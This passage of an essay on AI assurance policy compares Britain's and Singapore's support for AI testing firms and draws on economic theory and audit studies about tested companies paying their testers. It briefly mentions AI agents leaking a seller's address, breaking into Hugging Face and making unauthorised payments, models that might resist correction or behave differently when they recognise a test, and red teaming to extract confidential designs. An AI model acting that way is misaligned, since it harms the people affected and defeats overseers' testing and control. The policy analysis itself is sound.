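AISI also supports the sector by giving away Inspect, the software it built for its own evaluations, so that new firms don't have to write or buy their own. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the results. To test the hospital chatbot, a firm could load its 1,000 questions, connect the chatbot, and write a scorer that compares each answer with the pharmacist's. If the supplier changed the underlying model, the firm could run the same test again with little extra work.

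Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They would like it to become the standard software for public bodies, developers and assurance firms. They expect it to favour British firms, which could work with the team that develops it and hire people who already know it.

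Inspect probably gives Britain only a small national advantage, because a firm in Singapore or California can download it too. But its free availability makes safety testing easier to check, since researchers elsewhere can rerun a test that an institute publishes for Inspect and look for mistakes. The same software runs commercial tests and tests for severe risks, so skill in using it transfers from one to the other. Of Britain's measures, the free release of Inspect best supports the claim that a commercial sector and public safety can share the same foundations.

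Firms that use Inspect still choose what to test, and they can use it to run superficial tests efficiently. A fault in such widely shared software could also distort many organisations' results at once. Maintaining it takes public money and the time of AISI's engineers, who also have to test frontier models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to do more for the assurance sector, warn against overstretching its technical staff.

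### What survived the change of prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week abolished DSIT, the department behind the roadmap. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that AISI and overall AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that an enlarged business department took over responsibility for AI growth and investment, and the culture department took over cyber security and digital skills.

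The assurance policy involves all three. The consortium's framework concerns digital skills, the sector is a matter of business growth, and AISI supplies much of the technical knowledge. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, considers AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement. A consultant who spoke to Ball did not expect to get any work done until September or October. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, ministers admitted that a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department, and said they hoped to assign them by the end of that month (summarised in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026).

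AISI was more prominent after the reorganisation than before. In October, the AI minister reported to Parliament on its tests of new models and called it the world's leading institute of its kind. The measurement centre also survived, since its call for evidence and its launch both came afterwards. The government's keynote speaker at the launch was to be Catherine Page, who covers AI adoption and AI sector growth at the business department. That suggests the business department is now responsible for assurance policy, or at least this part of it.

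The outlook for the rest of the roadmap is less clear. In May 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the House of Commons that "developing a wider AI assurance sector" was one of three things the government was doing to ensure responsible AI (Westminster Brief). Burnham kept him in charge of AI and let him attend Cabinet. But his October statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), does not mention the roadmap, the fund, the consortium or the assurance sector. It covers AISI, cyber defence, plans for incidents involving AI agents, and ways to verify what developers claim about their systems. The statement was about protecting the country from powerful AI, so the omission does not prove that he has dropped the sector policy, but it does show that he could describe the government's main defences without it.

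The new arrangement separates the state's testing of frontier models from the promotion of commercial assurance. That could protect AISI from pressure to boost the sector's sales. It could also leave policy for the sector to officials whose main task is economic growth and who have less day-to-day contact with the people studying severe risks.

### How Singapore matches testers with customers

Singapore's programme began by introducing organisations to AI testers in the 2025 pilot, which found a tester for Changi General Hospital. The government found partners, offered guidance and collected what they learned, but did not carry out the tests. Some testers worked for free in the hope of later business. An introduction gives a hospital that has never bought an AI test a place to start. A young testing firm gains more from testing a real product than from a small grant, because it can show the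 work to other customers.

The pilot led to a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which has covered 30 applications in 14 sectors. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, a guide for participants, sets the conditions for entry. The product must use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, with some exceptions for older image and video technology. It must be in use or intended for use, so pure experiments do not qualify. The test must examine how the application works, rather than review management procedures or the underlying model.

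Singapore also requires each test to add something to what the organisers already know. In July 2025, a test could do this by covering an AI agent, a new type of risk or an industry missing from the pilot, or by using a more automated method. This rule keeps Singapore from repeating the same routine chatbot test. A British fund could adopt it at no cost.

Participants agree to publish how they tested, including the application and its underlying model, the risks they considered, the tests and measures they chose, the threshold for a good result, the difficulties they met and the effort it took. A hospital that tests later can learn from this account. The results remain confidential to the tester and its client. IMDA sees them only if one of the two asks to share them and IMDA agrees. Singapore's regulators may observe the testing unless a participant objects.

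Confidentiality probably brings in companies that would otherwise stay away, since few hospitals would volunteer to publish their chatbot's worst answers. It also limits what anyone else can learn. Suppose two firms publish equally impressive accounts of how they tested medical chatbots, but one missed the dangerous answers. Another hospital couldn't tell which firm to hire. The sandbox therefore leaves in place much of the information problem that the economic case for intervention started from. Requiring participants to report serious faults to IMDA without naming the product would help, though it might deter a few of them.

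Money is a smaller part of the scheme. IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for guidance or introductions and, according to the guide, are working towards paying part of the tester's fee. The subsidy would go to the business that has its product tested, and one criterion would be testing in Singapore.

That criterion could affect which tester a customer chooses. For example, a hospital might be offered testing for its chatbot at S$50,000 by a firm working remotely from London and at S$60,000 by a firm working in Singapore. If the government paid half of the Singapore fee (the guide gives no rate), the hospital would pay S$30,000 and would probably choose that offer even if the London firm were better at finding medical errors. Foreign companies could meet the criterion by sending staff to Singapore or opening an office there. The criterion is presumably meant to bring testing work to Singapore,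 but for safety it would be better to pay for the most capable tester wherever the work happens.

### One firm's route to accreditation

Through the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, the government moves from introducing testers to vouching for them. A firm must sell testing as a service to apply, so a company that offers only testing software does not qualify.

The engineers first state which kinds of test they can do, such as finding false statements about medicines or leaks of patient records. The AI Verify Foundation checks those claims against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. This is a sensible way to assess specialist firms, which do not have to be good at everything. The guidelines also influence which skills are worth having, because a firm that has invented a test for an unusual danger may find it harder to have that work recognised than a firm that follows the kit.

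The foundation then assesses the company itself, including its track record, finances, capacity and commitment to do business in Singapore. These checks protect a hospital from hiring a tester that goes bankrupt before finishing the job. They could also count against a new company with excellent engineers but only a few months of accounts, even though support for a young industry ought to help such firms.

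The engineers pay no fee, and if they succeed they can contribute to emerging testing standards and meet customers through the foundation. After 12 months they have to apply for renewal, and the requirements may have changed. The short term suits a field where methods quickly become outdated. It also partly addresses the British worry about approving methods before experts agree on them, because the foundation can correct the requirements within a year if the starter kit turns out to have missed something important.

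Because the foundation charges no fee, it does not depend on income from the firms it judges. It still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants more testers and has taken on the job of finding them work. No one has yet shown that accredited firms find more faults than unaccredited ones. A simple trial would be to give several firms of each kind the same chatbot with known faults planted in it, and publish how many each group found.

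The foundation expected to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. The first five accreditations came two weeks after that quarter ended, so it started roughly on time. By then, Britain's consortium had spent four months preparing its code and skills framework. Singapore has moved faster because it was willing to judge firms against voluntary guidelines, while Britain wanted to define the profession first. Customers in Singapore get some help now, but the first guidelines may reward the wrong skills.

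### Voluntary demand and the state as a customer

None of these British or Singaporean measures requires a company to have its AI tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks market forces might professionalise the field without such a requirement. There is some support for this view, as BSI and PECB sought accreditation for AI management systems, presumably because they expected customers, though no general British law required their certificates.

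Voluntary demand can fund a profession without making it strict. A company that buys assurance for its reputation wants a respected name on the report, and it may be just as happy with a quick review as with a difficult test. Doctors and lawyers face stronger discipline because the law bars unregistered people from certain kinds of work, whereas an AI auditor who leaves a voluntary register can keep selling audits.

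The state can create firmer demand by being a customer. Defence is an obvious place to start because a ministry can require independent tests in its contracts and decide how thorough they should be. It also has reason to pay for tests of rare but disastrous failures that a private company might ignore. But the Alan Turing Institute's January 2026 study found that both demand and supply were limited in British defence and security. Each side may be waiting for the other, because a testing firm will hesitate to hire people with security clearance before it has a contract, and a ministry will hesitate to require tests that few firms can perform.

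Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a solution to this for critical infrastructure such as power and water. AISI would help define what tests such systems need, and UKAS would approve domestic firms that can do them, giving public bodies a list of suppliers. The approval could also help the firms win private customers. Limiting the list to British firms makes sense where a test would expose secret weaknesses in the power grid, but elsewhere it could protect mediocre testers from better foreign ones.

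Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems used in health care, should try to have it verified or certified in advance. The government may help smaller firms with the cost, and public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been verified or certified. A certificate therefore helps a supplier win public contracts, which is a much stronger reason to get one than wanting to appear trustworthy. But suppliers also have a reason to look for the certifier with the easiest test, so the policy's value depends on how strictly the government supervises certifiers.

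The European Commission and EU member states have committed more than €220 million to four networks of testing facilities, which serve health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. A small company with a hospital robot can test it there in realistic conditions before using it with patients, for less than it would cost to build its own test ward. This suits products that work in a physical setting, where a list of questions would reveal little. The budget is roughly seventeen times Britain's £11 million fund, and almost all of it goes to testing products that companies already intend to sell.

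## Which tests buyers pay for

Subsidies and introductions can bring customers to a tester, but the customers still choose which tests to buy. If a commercial sector grows by selling tests that identifiable customers will pay for, its engineers will mostly get better at those tests.

### Five features of a marketable test

Buyers are most likely to pay for a test if they would bear the loss it guards against. In its starter kit, IMDA expects organisations to test an application when its mistakes could have reputational or legal consequences. This makes sense for a business, but it leaves out harm to strangers who never learn what caused it. A law can shift that loss to the buyer, as New York's law on bias audits does for employers. Insurers could do the same by refusing to cover untested systems, but in 2025 ICAEW quoted an expert who said they were not yet doing so.

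Buyers also want results they can repeat and compare. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in Singapore's 2025 pilot asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Repeatable tests also suit sellers, who can design a test once and sell it many times.

Cost matters because few organisations have a large budget for testing. In 14 of the pilot's 17 cases, testers used a language model to mark the answers, and in 13 they used people, often to check the model's marking. IMDA advises organisations that cannot afford a full set of test questions to run part of it, and to consider more thorough tests if the results are poor. Running fewer questions saves money but can miss rare faults. If a chatbot gets 1 answer in 200 dangerously wrong, testers will almost certainly find the problem with 1,000 questions, but have only about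 a 39% chance of finding it with 100.

A test is easier to sell if it needs little access to confidential systems. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, reports that assurance firms find it especially hard to get into a client's systems when another company supplied the AI. Some firms place their own staff in the client's team, and others have the client require access in its contract with the supplier. A test that needs only the finished product avoids the problem. The Singaporean company ST Engineering plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in robots, drones and robotaxis. According to Chee, it can look for weaknesses without seeing the original source code.

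The last feature is a clear pass or score, which a hospital board can act on more easily than a long discussion of uncertainty. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how its free software grades an application from A to E. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could therefore respond unsafely to 80 prompts and still pass, though any failure on a high-stakes subject would need investigation.

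The table rates tests for five risks from the point of view of a business that has built an application on someone else's model. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Risk | Buyer bears the loss | Repeatable and comparable | Cheap to run | Needs little secret access | Clear pass or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Data leaks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
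| Bias | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Help with weapons | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Loss of control | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Businesses have good reason to pay for tests for wrong answers and data leaks because they face the resulting complaints and lawsuits, and testers can check for both using the same interface as ordinary users. Results are harder to compare between businesses because each has its own documents and records. For this reason, IMDA recommends no ready-made benchmark for data leaks or bias.

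Most of the loss from bias falls on the person the system treats unfairly. A recruiter bears some of it if the case reaches a court or a newspaper. In Singapore's pilot, MIND Interview, whose tool screens job candidates, measured bias with impact ratios. These compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio is 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate, but people disagree about which ratio is fair and whether a ratio is the right measure.

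Multiple-choice biology questions are a cheap way to test a model, but correct answers do not prove that the model would help a novice make a weapon. A more convincing experiment would compare how far people get on a related laboratory task with and without the model. This experiment takes specialists, time and tight security, and the tester may need a version of the model without its usual refusals.

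Loss of control is rated "partly" for the buyer's loss because a business would suffer if its own AI agent deleted records or made unauthorised payments. The business would pay to check the agent's permissions, but it has much less reason to fund research into whether the underlying model would resist correction. Such research is also hard to repeat reliably, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

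Some of the five features matter more than others. If no buyer would suffer the loss, a test will probably stay unsold however cheap it is. But buyers may pay for even an expensive test if the law requires it. Drug companies, for example, pay for long clinical trials because they cannot sell a new medicine without them. Governments can therefore change which tests are marketable.

### A model of work with several tasks

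The concern that sales incentives will distort testing has a basis in economic theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics argued for a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

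In the model, the worker divides effort between two tasks and finds each additional hour of work harder than the last. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a reward for measured performance. The worker puts more effort into the measured task until the extra reward no longer outweighs the extra strain. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a higher reward for one reduces effort on the other. An employer who cannot measure the second task can encourage it only by lowering the reward for the first.

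For a worker who does not mind risk, the best reward for the measured task is:

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The displacement rate, C₁₂ / C₂₂, reflects how the worker's costs interact and equals the unmeasured effort lost for each additional unit of measured effort. The best reward is therefore the value gained minus the value displaced. For a worker who dislikes risk, the reward moves closer to zero as the measurement gets noisier.

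Sometimes a buyer does best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a home. The customer can see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. If the builder finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on detail, any bonus for speed will lead them to put all their effort into speed. The customer is better off paying a fixed price, provided the builder takes enough pride in the work to do some of it without a bonus.

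The displacement rate can also be negative. If practice at the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, rewarding the first will increase both. This is the mathematical form of the argument that commercial testers' skills transfer to testing for severe risks. The theory can support either side, depending on how testers' skills and time interact.

Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, found that agents can also concentrate too much of their effort on some tasks and, as a result, take too little risk. In AI testing, test designers might keep refining a familiar test and rarely attempt a new one that could fail.

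### A subsidy and two tests

Suppose a tester earns £1,500 a day from test A, which looks for data leaks in banks' chatbots. Each day of testing also brings £1,000 of benefit to the public (people other than the client). Test B, which looks for signs that a model would evade human control, would bring the public £5,000 of benefit a day, but nobody will pay for it. If the government introduces a 20% subsidy on sales, the tester earns £1,800 a day from test A but still nothing from test B, because test B has no sales to subsidise.

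Before the subsidy, the tester worked 200 days a year and spent 20 of them on test B out of interest. The public benefit was 180 × £1,000 plus 20 × £5,000, or £280,000. With the subsidy, each day on test B means giving up £1,800 instead of £1,500. If the tester cuts test B to 10 days, the public benefit falls to £240,000, while sales excluding the subsidy rise from £270,000 to £285,000. The subsidy then costs the government £57,000, and the government can report that the sector has grown.

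The subsidy could still do good by attracting new people. Someone who leaves advertising to spend 200 days a year on test A adds £200,000 of public benefit. One such recruit would offset the loss from five testers who each switched ten days from test B to test A. Together, the six people would do 250 more days of test A and 50 fewer of test B, so the break-even displacement rate in this example is one day of test B for every five additional days of test A.

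Few commercial firms are likely to do much unpaid work on test B, so a subsidy would displace that work mainly by drawing staff away from national institutes, universities and non-profits. More encouragingly, Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. By the same reasoning, firms could compete to sell test A while salaried public staff worked on test B. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the employer decides who does which job, and a government cannot stop its scientists from leaving for better pay at a testing firm.

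Frontier Economics suggested five areas for British policy: awareness of AI risks, incentives to take up assurance, accreditation, research and development, and consortiums. A subsidy on sales, as in the example, would be one such incentive. Research funding may not have the same effect, because it can pay for tests that have no buyers. Singapore's plan to pay part of a tester's fee is closer to the example than Britain's innovation fund is.

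### What British business leaders knew and why companies bought

British evidence covers buyers' knowledge more than their purchases. For *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, Houghton and King (2024) ran an online survey of 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 leaders in recruitment, finance, and connected and autonomous vehicles. The government commissioned the work to find out whether businesses understood the language of assurance and would use a tool to translate it.

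| Technique | Leaders familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards | 37% |
| Red teaming | 35% |

(A conformity assessment checks whether something meets stated requirements, and a model card is a short document about a model's uses and limits.)

These figures measure how familiar leaders were with each term, so they don't rank demand. British employers carry out risk assessments for fires and heavy lifting, so a manager may know the term without having assessed an AI system. Houghton and King point out that leaders recognised terms from established business processes. Red teaming was the least familiar term, yet firms performed it in Singapore's pilot a year later. Vulcan, for example, tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal confidential designs. Specialists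 also use red teaming to study severe risks, so the 35% figure does not measure interest in those risks either.

The interviews are more helpful on what worries buyers. People who worked on autonomous vehicles talked about physical safety, while those in finance and recruitment talked about bias and fairness. Each group worried about the harm the public would blame on its industry. This fits the idea that companies test for losses they would bear, but 30 interviews in three industries cannot establish that for the whole economy.

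The evidence on motives comes from Frontier's economic analysis, not from the survey. In DSIT's summary, the analysis suggests that most users of assurance buy it to protect their reputation and may not appreciate what else it can do. Assurance firms told the DRCF the same thing, but they were describing their customers, who may have other reasons they do not tell the firms.

A company that cares about its reputation may still take severe risks seriously. If people learned that an AI model had helped terrorists make a weapon, its developer's reputation would suffer badly, but the reputation of a hospital whose chatbot used the same model would suffer much less. The public does little to correct this. DSIT found that people, like businesses, worry about a limited range of risks, so companies get no clear signal from their buying decisions about which risks matter most.

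Growing demand from foreign law also affects what sellers offer. Assurance firms told the DRCF that they were prioritizing the EU AI Act and were not yet ready to offer services for Britain's rules on online safety and digital competition. Some warned that standards without enforceable rules could reduce assurance to box-ticking. If sellers follow the law this closely, a government could create a market for a neglected test by making it compulsory.

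In a more recent DRCF survey, 88% of firms said they used formal standards. Asking about use is a closer measure of behaviour than asking about familiarity. But a firm can follow a standard without hiring a tester, and the answers depend on what each firm counts as using a standard.

### How Singapore's deployers chose their risks

In Singapore's pilot, deployers were most interested in accuracy and robustness, followed by compliance with existing rules and content safety. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how each deployer first listed the risks that mattered most to its own application. The participants then tested the ones they could cover between February and May 2025.

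The individual choices were practical. Standard Chartered, a bank, wanted to know whether emails drafted by AI would break the rules on investment advice. Fourtitude, which had built a chatbot for public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried that the chatbot would offend religious and racial sensitivities. Checkmate, which runs a scam-detection service, feared that criminals would trick its system into approving a fraudulent message. Changi Airport measured how often its assistant refused questions it should have answered, because such refusals waste the airport's money even though they pose little danger to the public.

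None of the foundation's seven examples of priority risks is a danger of the underlying model, such as help with weapons. This is not surprising, since twelve of the 17 applications served an organisation's own staff and most had a person involved in the process. Even a customer-facing application, such as a utility company's chatbot, would be an unlikely place for a criminal to seek help with a weapon.

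The pilot also casts some doubt on the claim that buyers prefer standardised tests. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check content safety, and usually wrote questions for the specific application. The demand for standardisation came partly from the testing firms. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted results from different vendors to be comparable, and Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity of testing. Buyers seem to want a test that fits their product, while testing firms want to reuse as much of each test as possible.

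These choices are also not quite purchases, because the deployers volunteered, some received free tests, and all had to finish within a few months. An organisation paying full price might have tested fewer risks.

Singapore's testing guidance began with four risks: hallucination (invented or wrong output), undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts (inputs designed to override an application's safeguards). IMDA added bias in decision making when it published version 1.0 of the starter kit in January 2026. In their sandbox guide, IMDA and AI Verify Foundation started from the original four risks and invited participants to consider others, such as threats to health or a lack of human oversight. But the sandbox does not accept tests of the underlying model.

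In the starter kit, IMDA tells organisations that they can rely partly on the developer's test results to judge how likely a problem in the model is. This saves thousands of businesses from repeating the same work, but if the developer missed a danger, an ordinary application test will probably miss it too.

The tests buyers pay for overlap somewhat with severe risks. IMDA allows no failures on benchmark questions about illegal content such as terrorism. Such a test checks whether the application refuses known requests, but not how much the model could help a determined expert who got past the refusals.

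Application testing can nevertheless catch problems that model testing misses. Adapting a model with new training data can weaken its safeguards, and connecting it to other systems can spread the damage from an attack. A developer that tested the model before these changes would see neither problem. If a clinic retrained a safe model on its own records and the model began to reveal patients' names, only a test of the finished application would be likely to catch the leak.

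### Whether the market can learn to test new dangers

The range of marketable tests can also grow, as it did with IMDA's October 2026 kit for AI agents. According to AsiaOne, IMDA wants testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, not just the final result. An agent that booked the right appointment by breaking into another system would then fail, though it would pass a test of the outcome alone.

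IMDA published the kit after a series of incidents involving AI agents. In one, Chee reports, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software. Once agents had caused trouble for real organisations, businesses might pay to check their behaviour, which is a small part of the loss-of-control problem.

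This is good evidence that commercial testing can go beyond chatbots' factual mistakes. However, it adapts most easily to dangers that produce small accidents before large ones. A company can learn from an agent that reveals an address, but it would be unwise to wait until a model helps someone make a biological weapon before testing for that risk.

The sandbox excludes underlying models, but Singapore's government addresses their risks outside its commercial programmes, through agreements to cooperate that are not yet tests. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating Anthropic's models, and announced this on the same day that Singapore named its first accredited testers (Koh,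 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

### Whether promotion causes the imbalance

Most of this evidence suggests that governments found an existing preference for marketable tests. Participants in the UK government's 2022 *Industry Temperature Check Barriers and Enablers to AI Assurance* already wanted lighter checks for low-risk uses and a combination of techniques for high-risk ones, before the 2024 growth programme. In Singapore, the pilot's deployers named their own priorities, and IMDA then drew on their experience to write the starter kit.

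Government promotion can still strengthen buyers' existing preferences. The first tool DSIT planned for its assurance platform was AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment of how well an organisation manages AI. DSIT hoped to build it into government purchasing, which would have given suppliers a reason to improve their management procedures but not to test for severe risks. Singapore's plan to subsidise tests in the sandbox would add money only for testing applications. At the October launch, IMDA's chief executive said the objective was to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence", and a programme with that objective will naturally concentrate on the worries that stop them from adopting AI.

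Sales figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. It would be better to compare the hours testers spend on each risk before and after a programme starts, in countries with and without one. Suppose the share of hours spent on severe risks falls from 5% to 3% in a country that promotes assurance, and from 5% to 4% in a similar country that does not. About half of the first country's fall would probably have happened anyway, and promotion may have caused the rest.

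The total number of hours matters as well as the share. If testers in the first country worked a million hours before the programme and two million after it, their time on severe risks would have risen from 50,000 hours (5%) to 60,000 (3%). Promotion would have made the sector less balanced, but the country would still have more work on severe risks. Whether the programme deserved credit for the extra 10,000 hours would depend on how much the sector would have grown without it.

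Employment records would help show whether new testers came from accountancy and ordinary software companies or from AISI and university research groups. The records should also cover people who left testing firms for public-sector work.

Singapore could run an experiment when it starts to pay part of testers' fees. It could give half of the applicants, chosen at random, a voucher for testing the risks in the starter kit, and the other half a voucher of equal value for any test, including tests of the underlying model. If both groups bought much the same tests, the kit would mostly reflect what customers already wanted. If the second group bought more tests of the model, the programme's rules would be reducing demand for them.

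## When the tested company pays the tester

The company that makes an AI product usually pays the tester who examines it, so the company can influence both the choice of test and the result. This arrangement is normal in other industries. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The arrangement saves public money, and the company can give the tester access to the product, but it also gives the company several ways to get a better report than its product deserves.

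### How the client can shape the result

Suppose the hospital will buy its chatbot only with an outside test report, and the supplier arranges the test. The supplier can ask several firms how they would mark ambiguous answers and hire the most lenient one. This can work even if every firm is honest, as long as they differ in strictness.

The supplier and the tester then agree on the scope. They might leave out the link to the booking system, or questions about double doses, because those features are still changing. The report could be accurate about everything it covers, but a board member who reads only the summary may not notice what was left out.

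The supplier also controls access. The UK government lists what a tester may need: the system's intended uses and limits, its training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of changes and monitoring, and documents about management. A tester with only a login can find wrong answers, but won't learn that nurses have complained 40 times about the same dosage table. Some reluctance is legitimate, since a careless supplier could hand over patient records the tester doesn't need. But the government also found that some companies put commercial delivery first. Engineers rushing to launch a product may have no time to answer a tester's questions.

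A tester paid a fixed fee profits by doing less work. A tester who hopes for next year's contract or consulting work also has a reason to please the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid its accountants, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

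Finally, the contract may let the supplier decide what to publish. Suppose a system has a dangerous fault, and each tester independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A supplier that has to publish its first report has a 20% chance of a clean one. If it can discard bad reports and hire more testers, its chance of getting at least one clean report from n testers is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% with three testers and 89% with ten. A responsible supplier would fix the fault after the first bad report, but the hospital cannot tell from a clean report whether the supplier fixed the fault or kept hiring testers until one missed it.

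### What changes when the state wants more testing firms

Promoting the sector increases the number of testers, which makes it easier for companies to shop for a favourable report. But growth can also make testers more independent. A firm with five equal clients loses 20% of its income if one leaves, while a firm with 50 loses 2% and so has less to lose by reporting bad results. The benefit is greatest for firms that test ordinary applications, because thousands of businesses could become their clients. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a firm that specialises in testing those models will depend on a few clients however much the rest of the sector grows.

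Supervisors who must also promote a sector can become lenient, because removing a careless firm from an approved list makes the sector look smaller. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which has both roles, faces this conflict.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from a study in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to cause serious pollution. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's water and air, and sent a report to the state's pollution board.

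Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

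Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

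Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

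The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Their average reading fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Capping the top 0.5% of readings shrinks the drop to 0.14, because part of it came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the board was more likely to act on large violations. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the board threatened closure or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared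 with less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

The trial also bears on whether to measure a testing sector by its sales. About 70% of plants filed audits under the new system, much the same as under the old one, so counting audits would not have revealed the improvement. The average fee almost doubled because honest work costs more, and a ministry tracking revenue would have seen that increase. Revenue growth can therefore accompany better testing, but in Gujarat it took a fixed fee, random assignment and back-checks to ensure that the extra money paid for accuracy.

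A firm that tests a chatbot for its supplier has much the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors. Back-checks would also suit AI. A second tester could ask the same version of the chatbot a sample of the same questions, and a large difference in the results would need an explanation.

But pollution is easier to check than a chatbot. The auditors and the back-checkers used the same standard methods and compared their readings with a legal limit. Two AI testers may disagree because they wrote different questions, and there may be no agreed pass mark. The chatbot may also change between their tests. And regulators in Britain don't routinely cut off a supplier's electricity after a bad report, so honest testing alone might change its behaviour less.

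### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

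That figure does not prove that fees caused the bad ratings, since many people who earned nothing from the ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia found that an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the first had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both suggest that commercial pressure made ratings too generous.

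A rating agency could choose an optimistic assumption about house prices and defend it as professional judgement, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had to invent readings. AI testers make similar choices when they decide how hard to try to make a model misbehave, or which answers count as harmful. A single letter grade, such as the A to E grades from Singapore's free testing software, can hide those choices from readers, as a credit rating can.

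Credit ratings had two safeguards that many AI tests lack. An agency could rate a large company from its public accounts without the company's permission, and over time investors could compare ratings with defaults. An AI tester needs the developer's consent to examine a frontier model beyond its public version, and catastrophic failures should be too rare to check the tests against.

AI testing is in a better position than credit rating in another respect. Regulators in many countries built credit ratings into their rules, so investors often needed a rating whether they trusted it or not. A British hospital that no longer trusts an AI tester can stop asking for its reports. Laws that require or reward certificates, like South Korea's rule on public purchasing, reduce that freedom and make supervising the certifiers more important.

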